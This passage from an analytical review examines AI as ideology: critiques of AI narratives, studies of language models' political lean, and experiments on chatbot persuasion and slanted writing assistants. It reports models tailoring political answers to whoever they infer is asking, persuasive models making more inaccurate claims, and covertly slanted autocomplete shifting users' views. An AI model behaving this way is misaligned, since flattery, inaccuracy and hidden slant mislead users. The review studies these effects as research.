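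This is good evidence that people at the top of the industry don't all talk the same way. The scores deserve less confidence, because Pérez-Urbina chose the labels and weights and doesn't report having anyone else label the same sentences. Nobody knows whether another reader would have produced similar numbers.

Pérez-Urbina's rules also don't separate excessive trust in technology from trust that it deserves. Refuting a criticism of AI adds to an executive's score for the doctrine, even if the criticism was wrong, and proposing a technical solution adds twice as much, even if the problem is a technical fault. To show that the trust is excessive, he would need separate evidence about what the technology can do.

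### Stories that may be false, and where they come from

Rehak (2025) addresses what the technology can do in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*. He discusses a dozen common stories about AI, including that it is autonomous, neutral and about to cause mass unemployment, and argues that they are false or misleading. He describes his article as a spotlight on the subject rather than a map. Because he did not collect texts systematically, the article can't show how often people tell these stories, and its value depends on his arguments.

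One of the better arguments, which develops Habermas's worry, is that companies sometimes present AI as a way to solve political problems without politics. This approach works well enough for predicting which part of a machine will fail, because nearly everyone agrees on the goal and roughly on the means. But if planners ask AI to design a more liveable city, someone first has to decide how much drivers' parking matters compared with cyclists' safety. If the software then recommends banning cars, people will ask what priorities its designers gave it and have the same political argument they would have had without AI. An employer who wants software to produce "better" phone calls has the same problem on a smaller scale.

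Rehak also thinks the unemployment story hides who is responsible. He argues that executives decide to cut jobs, so AI doesn't take them. That is a fair point about blame, but executives can only replace workers with software that does enough of their work. The story could therefore hide who is responsible and still be right about how many jobs disappear.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person can. They attribute much of the motivation to seven overlapping outlooks whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want technology to take people beyond their biological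 limits, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

Gebru and Torres trace these outlooks to twentieth-century eugenics in Britain and the United States. They argue that its discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that companies evade accountability by talking about safety and benefiting humanity. They also argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety because it has no defined purpose, and they urge researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead. They see such tasks as a protection against the ideology, which partly conflicts with the view of Zhang and colleagues that the ideology works by dividing life into things AI can do.

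In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), a reply published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan objects that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context. A philosopher may ask, for example, whether a vast number of barely happy people would be better than a few very happy ones without wanting anyone to create the larger population. *Asterisk* has links to effective altruism and so has a stake in the argument, but this doesn't make Brennan's reply wrong.

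Gebru and Torres could answer that the seven groups needn't agree with one another, as long as each gives people a reason to want AGI. They would still need to show that these reasons affect decisions, since an investor might fund an AGI company only to make money. The historical link to eugenics is also weaker evidence than it seems. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were both eugenicists, and researchers still use correlations because they work. Finding out whether people who build AGI hold discriminatory attitudes today requires evidence about those people.

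### Useful to the company, and possibly true

AI companies profit when people believe in their models' capabilities, but this doesn't show that the models lack them. Smoke alarm makers also profit when people believe that house fires kill, and that belief is true. The companies' financial interest is still a reason to look for outside evidence. A score on a private test written by OpenAI deserves less trust than one from an independent organisation.

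Independent tests show that some capabilities have risen steeply in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported a score of 62.7 per cent that September. This doesn't show that a model can do any particular thing on a company's list, such as raise a child's understanding of nostalgia. But it is evidence against the view that all talk of rapidly growing capabilities is hype.

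It also counts against some of Rehak's claims. He calls "general purpose" a greatly misleading marketing term and suggests that language models could be useful for entertainment, artistic inspiration, spam and help with programming, a list that already looks too short. His claim that AI systems can't be responsible for what they do holds up better, because a higher test score wouldn't make a model responsible for anything.

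The same test shows how a company could mislead people with true statements. The foundation also ran GPT-6 Astra with supporting software that included features designed by OpenAI, and the model scored 99.9 per cent. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure for comparing models, but OpenAI announced that its model "saturates" the test, which fits only the higher figure. Both figures are accurate, but someone who sees only the higher one will judge the model differently against its rivals. Studies of company language are well suited to catching this kind of selection.

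Zhang and colleagues would say that none of this affects their argument, because they are concerned with what the talk does. They mostly keep to that concern, but their conclusion also calls the ambition to build AGI "categorically impossible". Nothing in their reading of the websites supports that claim, which would require an argument about machines.

The official position of these studies, that the effects of talk about AI don't depend on whether it is true, is a testable claim about cause and effect. Suppose two companies make equally grand claims on their websites for software that scores call-centre workers. One product works, and the other gives polite workers low scores. If managers renew both contracts, the talk is effective even when it is false. If they soon drop the bad product, much of the apparent influence of the talk came from software that worked as promised.

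MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) covers research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. An employer who dismissed programmers because of the first figure would be relying on a true statement that is a poor guide to what the company could now do without them.

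The effect of a statement also depends on who makes it. A seller can use the claim that the software detects irritation in a worker's voice to persuade a manager to buy it, and a union representative can use the same claim to get a labour inspector to investigate. Zhang and colleagues could reply that the representative has already accepted that irritation is something to detect and score. Perhaps she has, but she can hardly object to the software without saying what it does.

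Zhang and colleagues studied marketing, but they think the features they found recur in academic papers and policy documents. Shevlane and Dafoe, for example, also divide activities into tasks and treat politeness as something a machine can judge. Zhang and colleagues accept, however, that other kinds of text may contain nuances and contradictions that marketing lacks. Shevlane and Dafoe describe judging politeness as a way to control employees, which is not how a seller would describe it to those employees. A critic who calls their account ideological in the critical sense would have to show more than that it contains a list.

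### Who chose the texts, and what readers made of them

In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren (2024) studied critics of AI instead of companies, and they chose their texts more openly than Zhang and colleagues or Rehak did. They published their exact search of a database of academic articles, which gave 1,212 results. One of them did most of the sorting by hand, using written criteria and taking the articles in random order, leaving 300 full articles in English. They admit that the method is partly circular, because their search words influenced what they found. They report that words related to class appear mostly in one distinct group of articles, while race and gender come up more widely. The critique of AI as an ideology of capitalism may therefore be a speciality of some critics rather than a view most of them share.

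Agreement between readers is harder to achieve. The three researchers who studied the company websites reached agreement by talking to one another. All three trained in language technology, and they say that growing insecurity in their own professions shaped their approach to the material. They might answer that interpretation isn't measurement, and that readers can look at the quoted pages and decide for themselves. That is a good answer for the claim that the lists treat unlike things as alike, but the quoted pages can't show how common such lists are or what they cause.

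None of these studies asked what readers came to believe. Pérez-Urbina deliberately makes no claims about this and calls for surveys and experiments. This leaves much unknown, because people who read a company's promises may admire them, skip them or laugh at them. If Abercrombie, Hill and Turner are right that ruling ideas mainly persuade the people in charge, the readers who matter most may be the managers who buy the software.

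Zhang and colleagues might reply that beliefs aren't the main issue. They follow the historian Erik Baker, who thinks such ideas survive because of people's circumstances, such as the decline of working-class institutions, and not simply because someone deceived them. But if those circumstances would lead insecure workers to AI tools anyway, the marketing on the websites may be a symptom of the situation and not one of its causes.

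AI companies may know more about which messages persuade buyers. *AIgemony* (Bahrami, 2025) describes how powerful groups create "dominant narratives", stories that make their position seem natural. In the final stage of this process, the groups release the story, watch how people react and adjust it. The account is conceptual, and Bahrami doesn't test it on AI companies. But firms that sell online often show visitors different versions of a page to see which one sells more, and records of such tests could show whether a list of capabilities persuades call-centre managers to buy.

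They still wouldn't show whether the list changed what managers think makes a good phone call. To test this, a researcher could give some managers a sales page that divides a call into empathy, compliance and persuasion, and give others a plain description of the same software. A month later, she could play both groups a recording of a long, kind conversation with a widow and ask them what was good about it.

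## Measurements of the political outlook of language models

Researchers have tried to measure how chatbots describe political subjects, such as a president or a war, which a company's sales page doesn't show. Most report that language models, the software behind chatbots, lean left. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) counted a dozen papers from 2022 to 2025 that reached this conclusion and none that reached the opposite one.

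Researchers describe a model as having a political outlook if its answers follow the pattern we would expect from a person with that outlook. They can do this without believing that software has convictions.

### Questionnaires, phrases and portraits

The simplest method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers who use it on models assume that the answers are some guide to what a model writes when someone asks for help with an essay. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) objects that such tests were designed for people and don't reflect how practitioners use a model.

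Another method compares a model's wording with that of politicians. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in the US Congress use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "illegal immigrants". He then had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. Every conversational model used language closer to the Democrats'. As a check, he applied the method to a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the results correlated strongly (0.80) with published ratings of each outlet's bias. But the method assumes that both parties' phrases are equally common in ordinary English. Rozado suspects that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" are more common than Republican ones such as "marine corps", in which case a model with no political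 leaning would sound slightly Democratic.

Researchers can also ask a model to describe political figures, then judge how flattering the descriptions are. Rozado did this for 290 people, using a second model to rate the texts, and found more flattering descriptions of people on the left. This method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, but it depends on a fair rater. It also assumes that an unflattering description reflects the model's politics and not the person's record.

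Rozado combined these measures with ratings of the policy recommendations and three questionnaires to rank 20 conversational models. All of them leaned left. Google made both the least biased model, the small Gemma 1.1 2B, and the two most biased, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, so a company's politics can't fully explain a model's score. Rozado's publisher, the Manhattan Institute, is a conservative think tank, which is a reason to check his choices, but university researchers using other methods have found the same general lean. Rozado says a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

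### Nineteen models describe 3,991 people

The best-known study of political portraits is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a preprint later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. It tested 19 models, including six from the United States, four from China and three from Russia, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as each model supports.

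They first asked a model simply to describe a person, with a prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", which gave no hint that anyone was studying politics. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They repeated this for 3,991 people, whom they had labelled with 61 tags, such as support for or hostility to the European Union, and calculated how favourably each model treated the people with each tag.

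The models differed mainly along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation in these averages. Answers in English, French and Spanish were nearer the progressive end than answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Buyl and colleagues also compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than the American models did.

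Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and the environment, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. In China, Alibaba's model seemed more international in outlook and Baidu's more domestic.

These results are good evidence that models differ by country and language, but the paper's title claims more. Buyl and colleagues didn't measure the views of anyone who works at these companies, and say they did not try to identify causes. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports a more careful claim by Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, that the models' views match those people commonly perceive their creators to hold.

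Each model also rated its own text, so if two models gave an activist different scores, they may have described her differently or read similar descriptions differently. The comparisons between companies seem especially unreliable. Buyl and colleagues found OpenAI's model similar to Grok, but Rozado ranked OpenAI's GPT-4o among the most left-leaning models and Grok as the second least left-leaning.

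### Thirty-one models vote in Congress

A model's score on a political questionnaire means little without people to compare it with. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 31 models with three groups of Americans. They asked each model to play a member of the House of Representatives voting on bills from 2023 and 2024, a Supreme Court justice deciding 59 cases, and a voter answering 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 people.

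How liberal the models appeared depended on the group they were compared with. On the scale that separates the parties in Congress, they fell between Democrats and Republicans. On a second scale, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights, the median model was more liberal than 86 per cent of Democrats in Congress. Most models also fell between the liberal and conservative justices. But the models were well to the left of ordinary voters, and most resembled people who call themselves strong Democrats.

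The average also hid a good deal. Mistral Nemo, a French model, gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion and strongly conservative ones on gun control and the police. To measure this kind of inconsistency, Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, and calculated the variance. If a share *p* of someone's answers are conservative, then

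variance = 1 − (2*p* − 1)²

The variance ranges from 0 for someone who always takes the same side to 1 for someone who splits evenly. The median voter scored about 0.8, which corresponds to taking one side in roughly 72 per cent of answers. Strong partisans averaged 0.6, or roughly 82 per cent, and the typical model was about as consistent as they were.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that models often hold "extreme" views that cancel out. Their evidence shows that the views conflict, but it is weaker on how extreme they are. The survey prompt allowed only two answers, such as "support" or "oppose", so a slight lean towards a policy looks the same as unconditional support. A model that picks the conservative answer to every question about guns will also appear to the right of the average strong Republican if even a few strong Republicans disagree with their party. Because the prompts began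 with "pretend", some answers may be predictions of how a typical voter would reply.

They also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people recruited online said whether they supported each of four policies. For some of the questions, chosen at random, participants first spent at least three minutes discussing the policy with a chatbot that had one-sided views on it. These discussions made participants 5 percentage points more likely to give the chatbot's answer. The effect was larger for immigration (7 points) and policing (8 points). About two thirds of the messages were requests for information and only 3.5 per cent asked for the chatbot's position, so most participants were not looking for an opinion. People who followed politics closely were swayed about as much as those who didn't.

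Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the conversations affected the answers. The design doesn't fully separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of thinking about a policy for longer, since the median participant spent 225 seconds on a question with a chatbot and 16 seconds without one. A comparison group that read a balanced article for three minutes would help separate the two.

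### What a test score measures

Researchers already knew that models answer differently when the wording changes. To test how much this matters, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from Google and Alibaba in 14 languages. They varied the instructions, the order of the options and the answer format, among other things, across 300 combinations. Most models still leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format each substantially affected a model's score. Requiring a model to explain itself before choosing an option also changed its score.

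The test's scoring formula is secret, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 sets of random answers to the website and worked out the formula from the results. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about whether free markets need restrictions on monopolies, affects neither. Random answers land in the centre on average, so a small model that hardly understands the questions can look like a moderate. A single set of random answers would typically miss the centre of the economic scale, which runs from −10 to 10, by about two points.

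A model's score also depends on who seems to be asking. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans. They compared each model's answers with those of real supporters of the two parties, and changed only a sentence at the start in which the asker described themselves:

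| How the asker is introduced | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel think language models usually score as left-wing partly because they tailor their answers to the person they infer is asking. When the two asked the models which answer the unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. Most models also guessed that the asker was a researcher, pollster or academic.

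There is strong evidence that models adapt to conservatives, but it is less certain why they ordinarily score as left-wing. Törnberg and Schimmel also introduced the asker as a retiree, a student and an ordinary American, and the answers hardly changed. If models leaned left mainly to please academics, introducing the asker as a retiree should have changed the answers more. The models may lean left unless someone gives them a reason not to.

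Studies can disagree about the same model. Neuman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a dozen scales and found no measurable lean, while Törnberg and Schimmel found that it tied for furthest left among six models on the Political Compass Test. The studies used different scales, and Neuman and colleagues compared the model's answers with its own estimate of what a typical American thinks.

We can therefore be fairly confident that the models tested so far lean left when an unidentified person asks them about American politics. We should be much less confident about exact scores and rankings, or about how a model will answer when it has information about the user. Companies also replace their models quickly, and none of these studies tested the newest ones from the leading American companies.

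### Training text, fine-tuning or company policy

A company builds a chatbot in two main steps. It first trains a base model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. It then trains the model further, using example answers and people's ratings, to make it helpful and safe. This second step is called post-training, and fine-tuning is one common form.

Neuman and colleagues propose four overlapping causes of the left-wing lean. The training text comes disproportionately from educated, urban, Western writers. The people who rate answers favor ones that avoid harm and exclusion. Academic ethics is mostly about universal principles such as fairness. And companies want to avoid controversy, which makes appeals to care and fairness safer than appeals to authority or purity. All four are reasonable suggestions, but they would produce much the same lean, so we can't tell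 from the lean alone which of them is responsible.

Comparing base models with finished ones is more informative. Rozado found only a mild left-wing lean in base models and a stronger one in the chatbots, and Neuman and colleagues also found that fine-tuning generally increased the lean. However, Rozado warns that base models often write incoherently, which could hide an existing outlook.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) made this comparison for attitudes to countries, using seven pairs of models from American, French and Chinese companies. In one scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace, and the second country shoots it down. The model has to decide which country was more justified. They swapped the countries' names and roles to measure whether a model favoured one country regardless of what that country did.

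Alibaba's base model was close to neutral about China. After post-training, the odds that it would side with China were about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training moved the model towards China if its maker was Chinese and away from China if its maker was Western.

This is the best evidence here that post-training matters, but chance alone would produce six or more matches out of seven, in one direction or the other, about one time in eight. The models were also small, and Alibaba's was the only Chinese one that ended up clearly favouring China. Even that model chose China's side only about as often as the other country's when it had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering.

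Bladon and Bent also can't tell whether any company intended these changes. A company might deliberately make its model favour a country, or people who rate answers for politeness might happen to prefer answers that favour it. Shevlane and Dafoe's task-based view would cover only the deliberate case, even if the accidental one reached just as many people.

A company could deliberately set a model's political outlook. Rozado's tests included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, whose makers had fine-tuned them on politically one-sided text. Their answers were generally left-wing and right-wing, respectively, and he notes that this kind of training is relatively cheap.

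### Governments that set rules for models' outlooks

China's government already regulates the outlook of AI services. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power.

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that models should not favour. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply these principles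 in contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures.

The Chinese measures prescribe a set of values for services used by the public, while the American order requires neutrality only in the models the government buys. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions.

Both governments will find such rules hard to apply. The American order depends partly on what a developer intended, which tests of a model's answers can't establish. A model that adapts to its user might also give conservative answers to an inspector who mentions being a Republican and liberal ones to everybody else. Telling a model to be neutral isn't enough either. When Bladon and Bent did this with Alibaba's model, its preference for China fell by 56 per cent on one version of the question and 36 per cent on another. *Geopolitical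 biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple instructions like this did little to reduce models' preference for particular countries' versions of history.

China's measures don't seem to have given every Chinese model the same outlook. All four Chinese companies in Bladon and Bent's study are subject to them, but only Alibaba's model clearly favored China. However, the study's scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the topics on which official pressure is probably strongest.

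Buyl and colleagues think governments shouldn't try to enforce neutrality. They argue, citing Foucault and Gramsci among others, that what counts as neutral depends on culture and ideology, so a government could use a neutrality rule to suppress views it dislikes. They would rather governments required companies to be open about their design choices and prevented a few models from dominating the market. De Bie compares this to protecting a free press. Rozado disagrees, and wants models to stay neutral between lawful values and independent organisations to monitor their bias.

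Buyl and colleagues are right that no description of a politician can satisfy everyone, but some descriptions are still more partisan than others. People can recognize obvious bias even when nobody can prove that a description is fair. Buyl and colleagues argue more convincingly that a government is a poor judge of descriptions of itself.

### Whom a lean serves

A consistent left-wing lean and a preference for China are both ideology in the descriptive sense. To call either one ideology in the critical sense, someone would have to show that it helps sustain an unjust order. Neuman and colleagues similarly think researchers use the word "bias" too freely for what may be a legitimate difference of principle.

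One of their scales measures system justification, the tendency to defend existing arrangements that Jost studies in people, with statements such as that people usually get what they deserve. Six of the seven models rated themselves less inclined to defend the system than a typical American, by an average of 10 points on a 65-point scale, though the figure for the typical American was again the models' own estimate. Even so, these models look more like critics of the existing order than its defenders. An employer could still use any of them to score phone calls, which shows how far apart the two senses can be.

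Critics on the left and right can also explain a left-wing lean by who benefits from it. A follower of Marx and Engels might say that liberal answers about civil rights suit a technology company, as long as its chatbot doesn't encourage users to ask who should own the company. A conservative might say that the same answers serve educated professionals, whose values the model presents as common sense. Either critic would have to show that someone gains when people rely on these models and that the models' outlook is part of the reason, neither of which can be shown by a model's position on the Political Compass.

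## Experiments and usage data on AI's influence on what people think

A model's political outlook matters to an account of power only if it affects the people who use the model. Researchers have looked for such effects in experiments, where people talk or write with an AI system, and in records of ordinary use. The task-based view fits cases where somebody instructs a chatbot to win an argument. It fits less well when nobody is arguing, and least well when nobody intends the effect.

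### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Shevlane and Dafoe count persuasion among their four interventions, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with the model for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to take and compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

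The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

To find out what made the difference, the researchers gave the models eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

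Training mattered more. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had a small, freely available model send that reply. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI's ability to predict people's responses to make it useful for control, and in these results, choosing replies by their predicted effect did make AI more persuasive. They also expected AI to work out which message suits each recipient, but such tailoring has added little so far. If a model that can run on a laptop can match even an older product from a leading company, persuasion may be one area where AI helps newcomers as well as existing authorities.

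Models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81 per cent of their factual claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

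### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled people. The preprint, from June 2026 and since revised, covers four experiments in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

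Ordinary members of the public moved people's attitudes by 4.7 points more than a non-political chat did, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the debaters by 8.3. AI moved attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who opposed the policy at first, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

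The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After eight hours of this, they did slightly better, though the improvement could have been chance. The AI still led by about 4 points.

Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed had a much larger effect. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under the limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

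The task-based view explains this result very well, since speed and volume seem to account for most of the advantage.

One of the experiments measured what people did as well as what they said. Participants talked with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This is power over others in Dahl's sense, though giving away a few pence costs people very little.

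Most of the change in attitudes did not last. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from the later experiments, five to ten months after most of the attitude conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous after four and a half months.

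An effect that fades within a year is useful to a political campaign in the last week before an election, but less useful for explaining how an unjust order survives for generations, unless somebody keeps renewing the effect. An employer could renew it, since call-centre workers return to work each day. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or build on it. They also point out that their participants were paid volunteers, and that few people outside a survey will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

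The preprint also describes a kind of power that would be easy to miss in a list of tasks. Even if both sides in a dispute have equally good AI, the companies that supply it could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company whose chatbot refused to make the case against workplace scoring would be putting up the kind of barrier to an issue that Bachrach and Baratz described, without having to persuade anyone that scoring is fair.

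### Writing with a slanted assistant

People can also change their minds when nobody has argued with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to reply to a post on an imitation Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, similar to the ones in email programs, that used GPT-3 to suggest at least two more sentences whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to favour one side. Participants could accept its suggestions by pressing a key, or ignore them.

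*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with a slanted AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the assistant's opinion. The researchers left a gap between the writing task and the survey to make it less obvious what they wanted to hear, but the survey could only measure a short-term change.

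Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion". In ordinary persuasion, somebody designs a message for an audience, and Shevlane and Dafoe also define persuasion this way. A writing assistant just makes some opinions easier to express than others, and this may happen without anyone intending it. The closest concept in Shevlane and Dafoe's account is the nudge, which they mention only briefly.

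The experiment doesn't quite test the accidental case, because the researchers chose the slant. If a company secretly slanted its email software in the same way, it would be performing a task in order to influence people, and the task-based view would cover it. Jakesch and colleagues also deliberately made the slant strong to see what was possible. Their first version of the assistant tended to drop its assigned opinion when a participant argued firmly for the other side, so they kept inserting hidden reminders. An assistant without such reminders might reinforce what people already think more often than it changes their minds.

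Several of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, and again found that people's attitudes moved towards the AI's position (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*), so the effect isn't limited to subjects on which few people have firm views.

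Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale. That is an eighth of the scale, about as large as the immediate effect of a whole conversation with a persuasive AI. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and control groups.

The researchers told some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning prevented the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that warnings can protect people from misinformation. A label on a writing assistant may therefore do little good. But a short warning is a much weaker remedy than the ones critics of ideology usually have in mind, such as Haslanger's consciousness raising.

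The researchers think that people changed their attitudes because they were, in effect, writing the biased opinions themselves. Slanted suggestions had a stronger effect than arguments that participants simply read, which supports this explanation. It also fits Althusser's view that belief follows from practice. But Particle.news reports that people moved towards the AI's view even when they didn't accept its text, so writing the words can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps seeing a suggested thought while trying to finish a sentence is enough.

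### Writing alike and thinking alike

These experiments all measured whether people moved towards one side of a question, but a system of thought could change without anyone changing sides. For example, call-centre workers might still disagree about whether their scores are fair while all coming to describe a good phone call in the same few words. Studies of homogenisation, in which AI makes different people's work more alike, come closer to measuring this kind of change.

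Jakesch and colleagues cite early studies in which people who wrote with automatic suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts with more standard phrases. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 studies that found AI assistance can make people's work more alike. In one of them, Padmakumar and He compared essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, and with a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback. Only the version with further training made the essays more alike. The parts that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the essays converged because the model kept supplying similar text. This evidence covers only the writing, so it doesn't show whether the writers' thinking changed.

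In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) examined whether this convergence disadvantages some people more than others. They gave 118 people from India and the United States writing tasks that drew on their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The Americans gained more efficiency from the suggestions, which also led Indian participants to write in a more Western style.

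That result resembles Bourdieu's account of how one way of speaking comes to rank above another, because people who already write in the favoured style benefit most. But a person can write in a Western style for an hour without thinking less of her own style. To find out whether the assistant has a lasting effect, researchers would have to look at how the Indian participants wrote without it a month later, and ask whether they now thought the Western style was better.

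*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for such changes to become permanent. Models learn people's beliefs from text and repeat them to users, who become more confident in those beliefs and write more text expressing them. Companies then train the next models on that text. Qiu and colleagues argue that this loop could reduce the variety of beliefs and entrench some false ones. They tested the idea in simulations with language models and in records of how people used GPT models. In the records, diversity dropped suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower.

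The simulations show that the loop can occur if people and models behave as Qiu and colleagues assume. The usage records are harder to interpret, because a new version may also attract different users or change what people ask for. What people type into a chatbot is only a small sample of what they think.

If the hypothesis is right, a list of tasks is least useful in this kind of case, because no one has the job of narrowing what people believe. Each step in the loop is a small service, such as finishing a sentence or answering a question, and usually somebody asked for it.

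### What people ask Claude to do

Experiments show how AI can affect people under conditions researchers choose. To study ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The data came from Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers, including Sharma, at the time.

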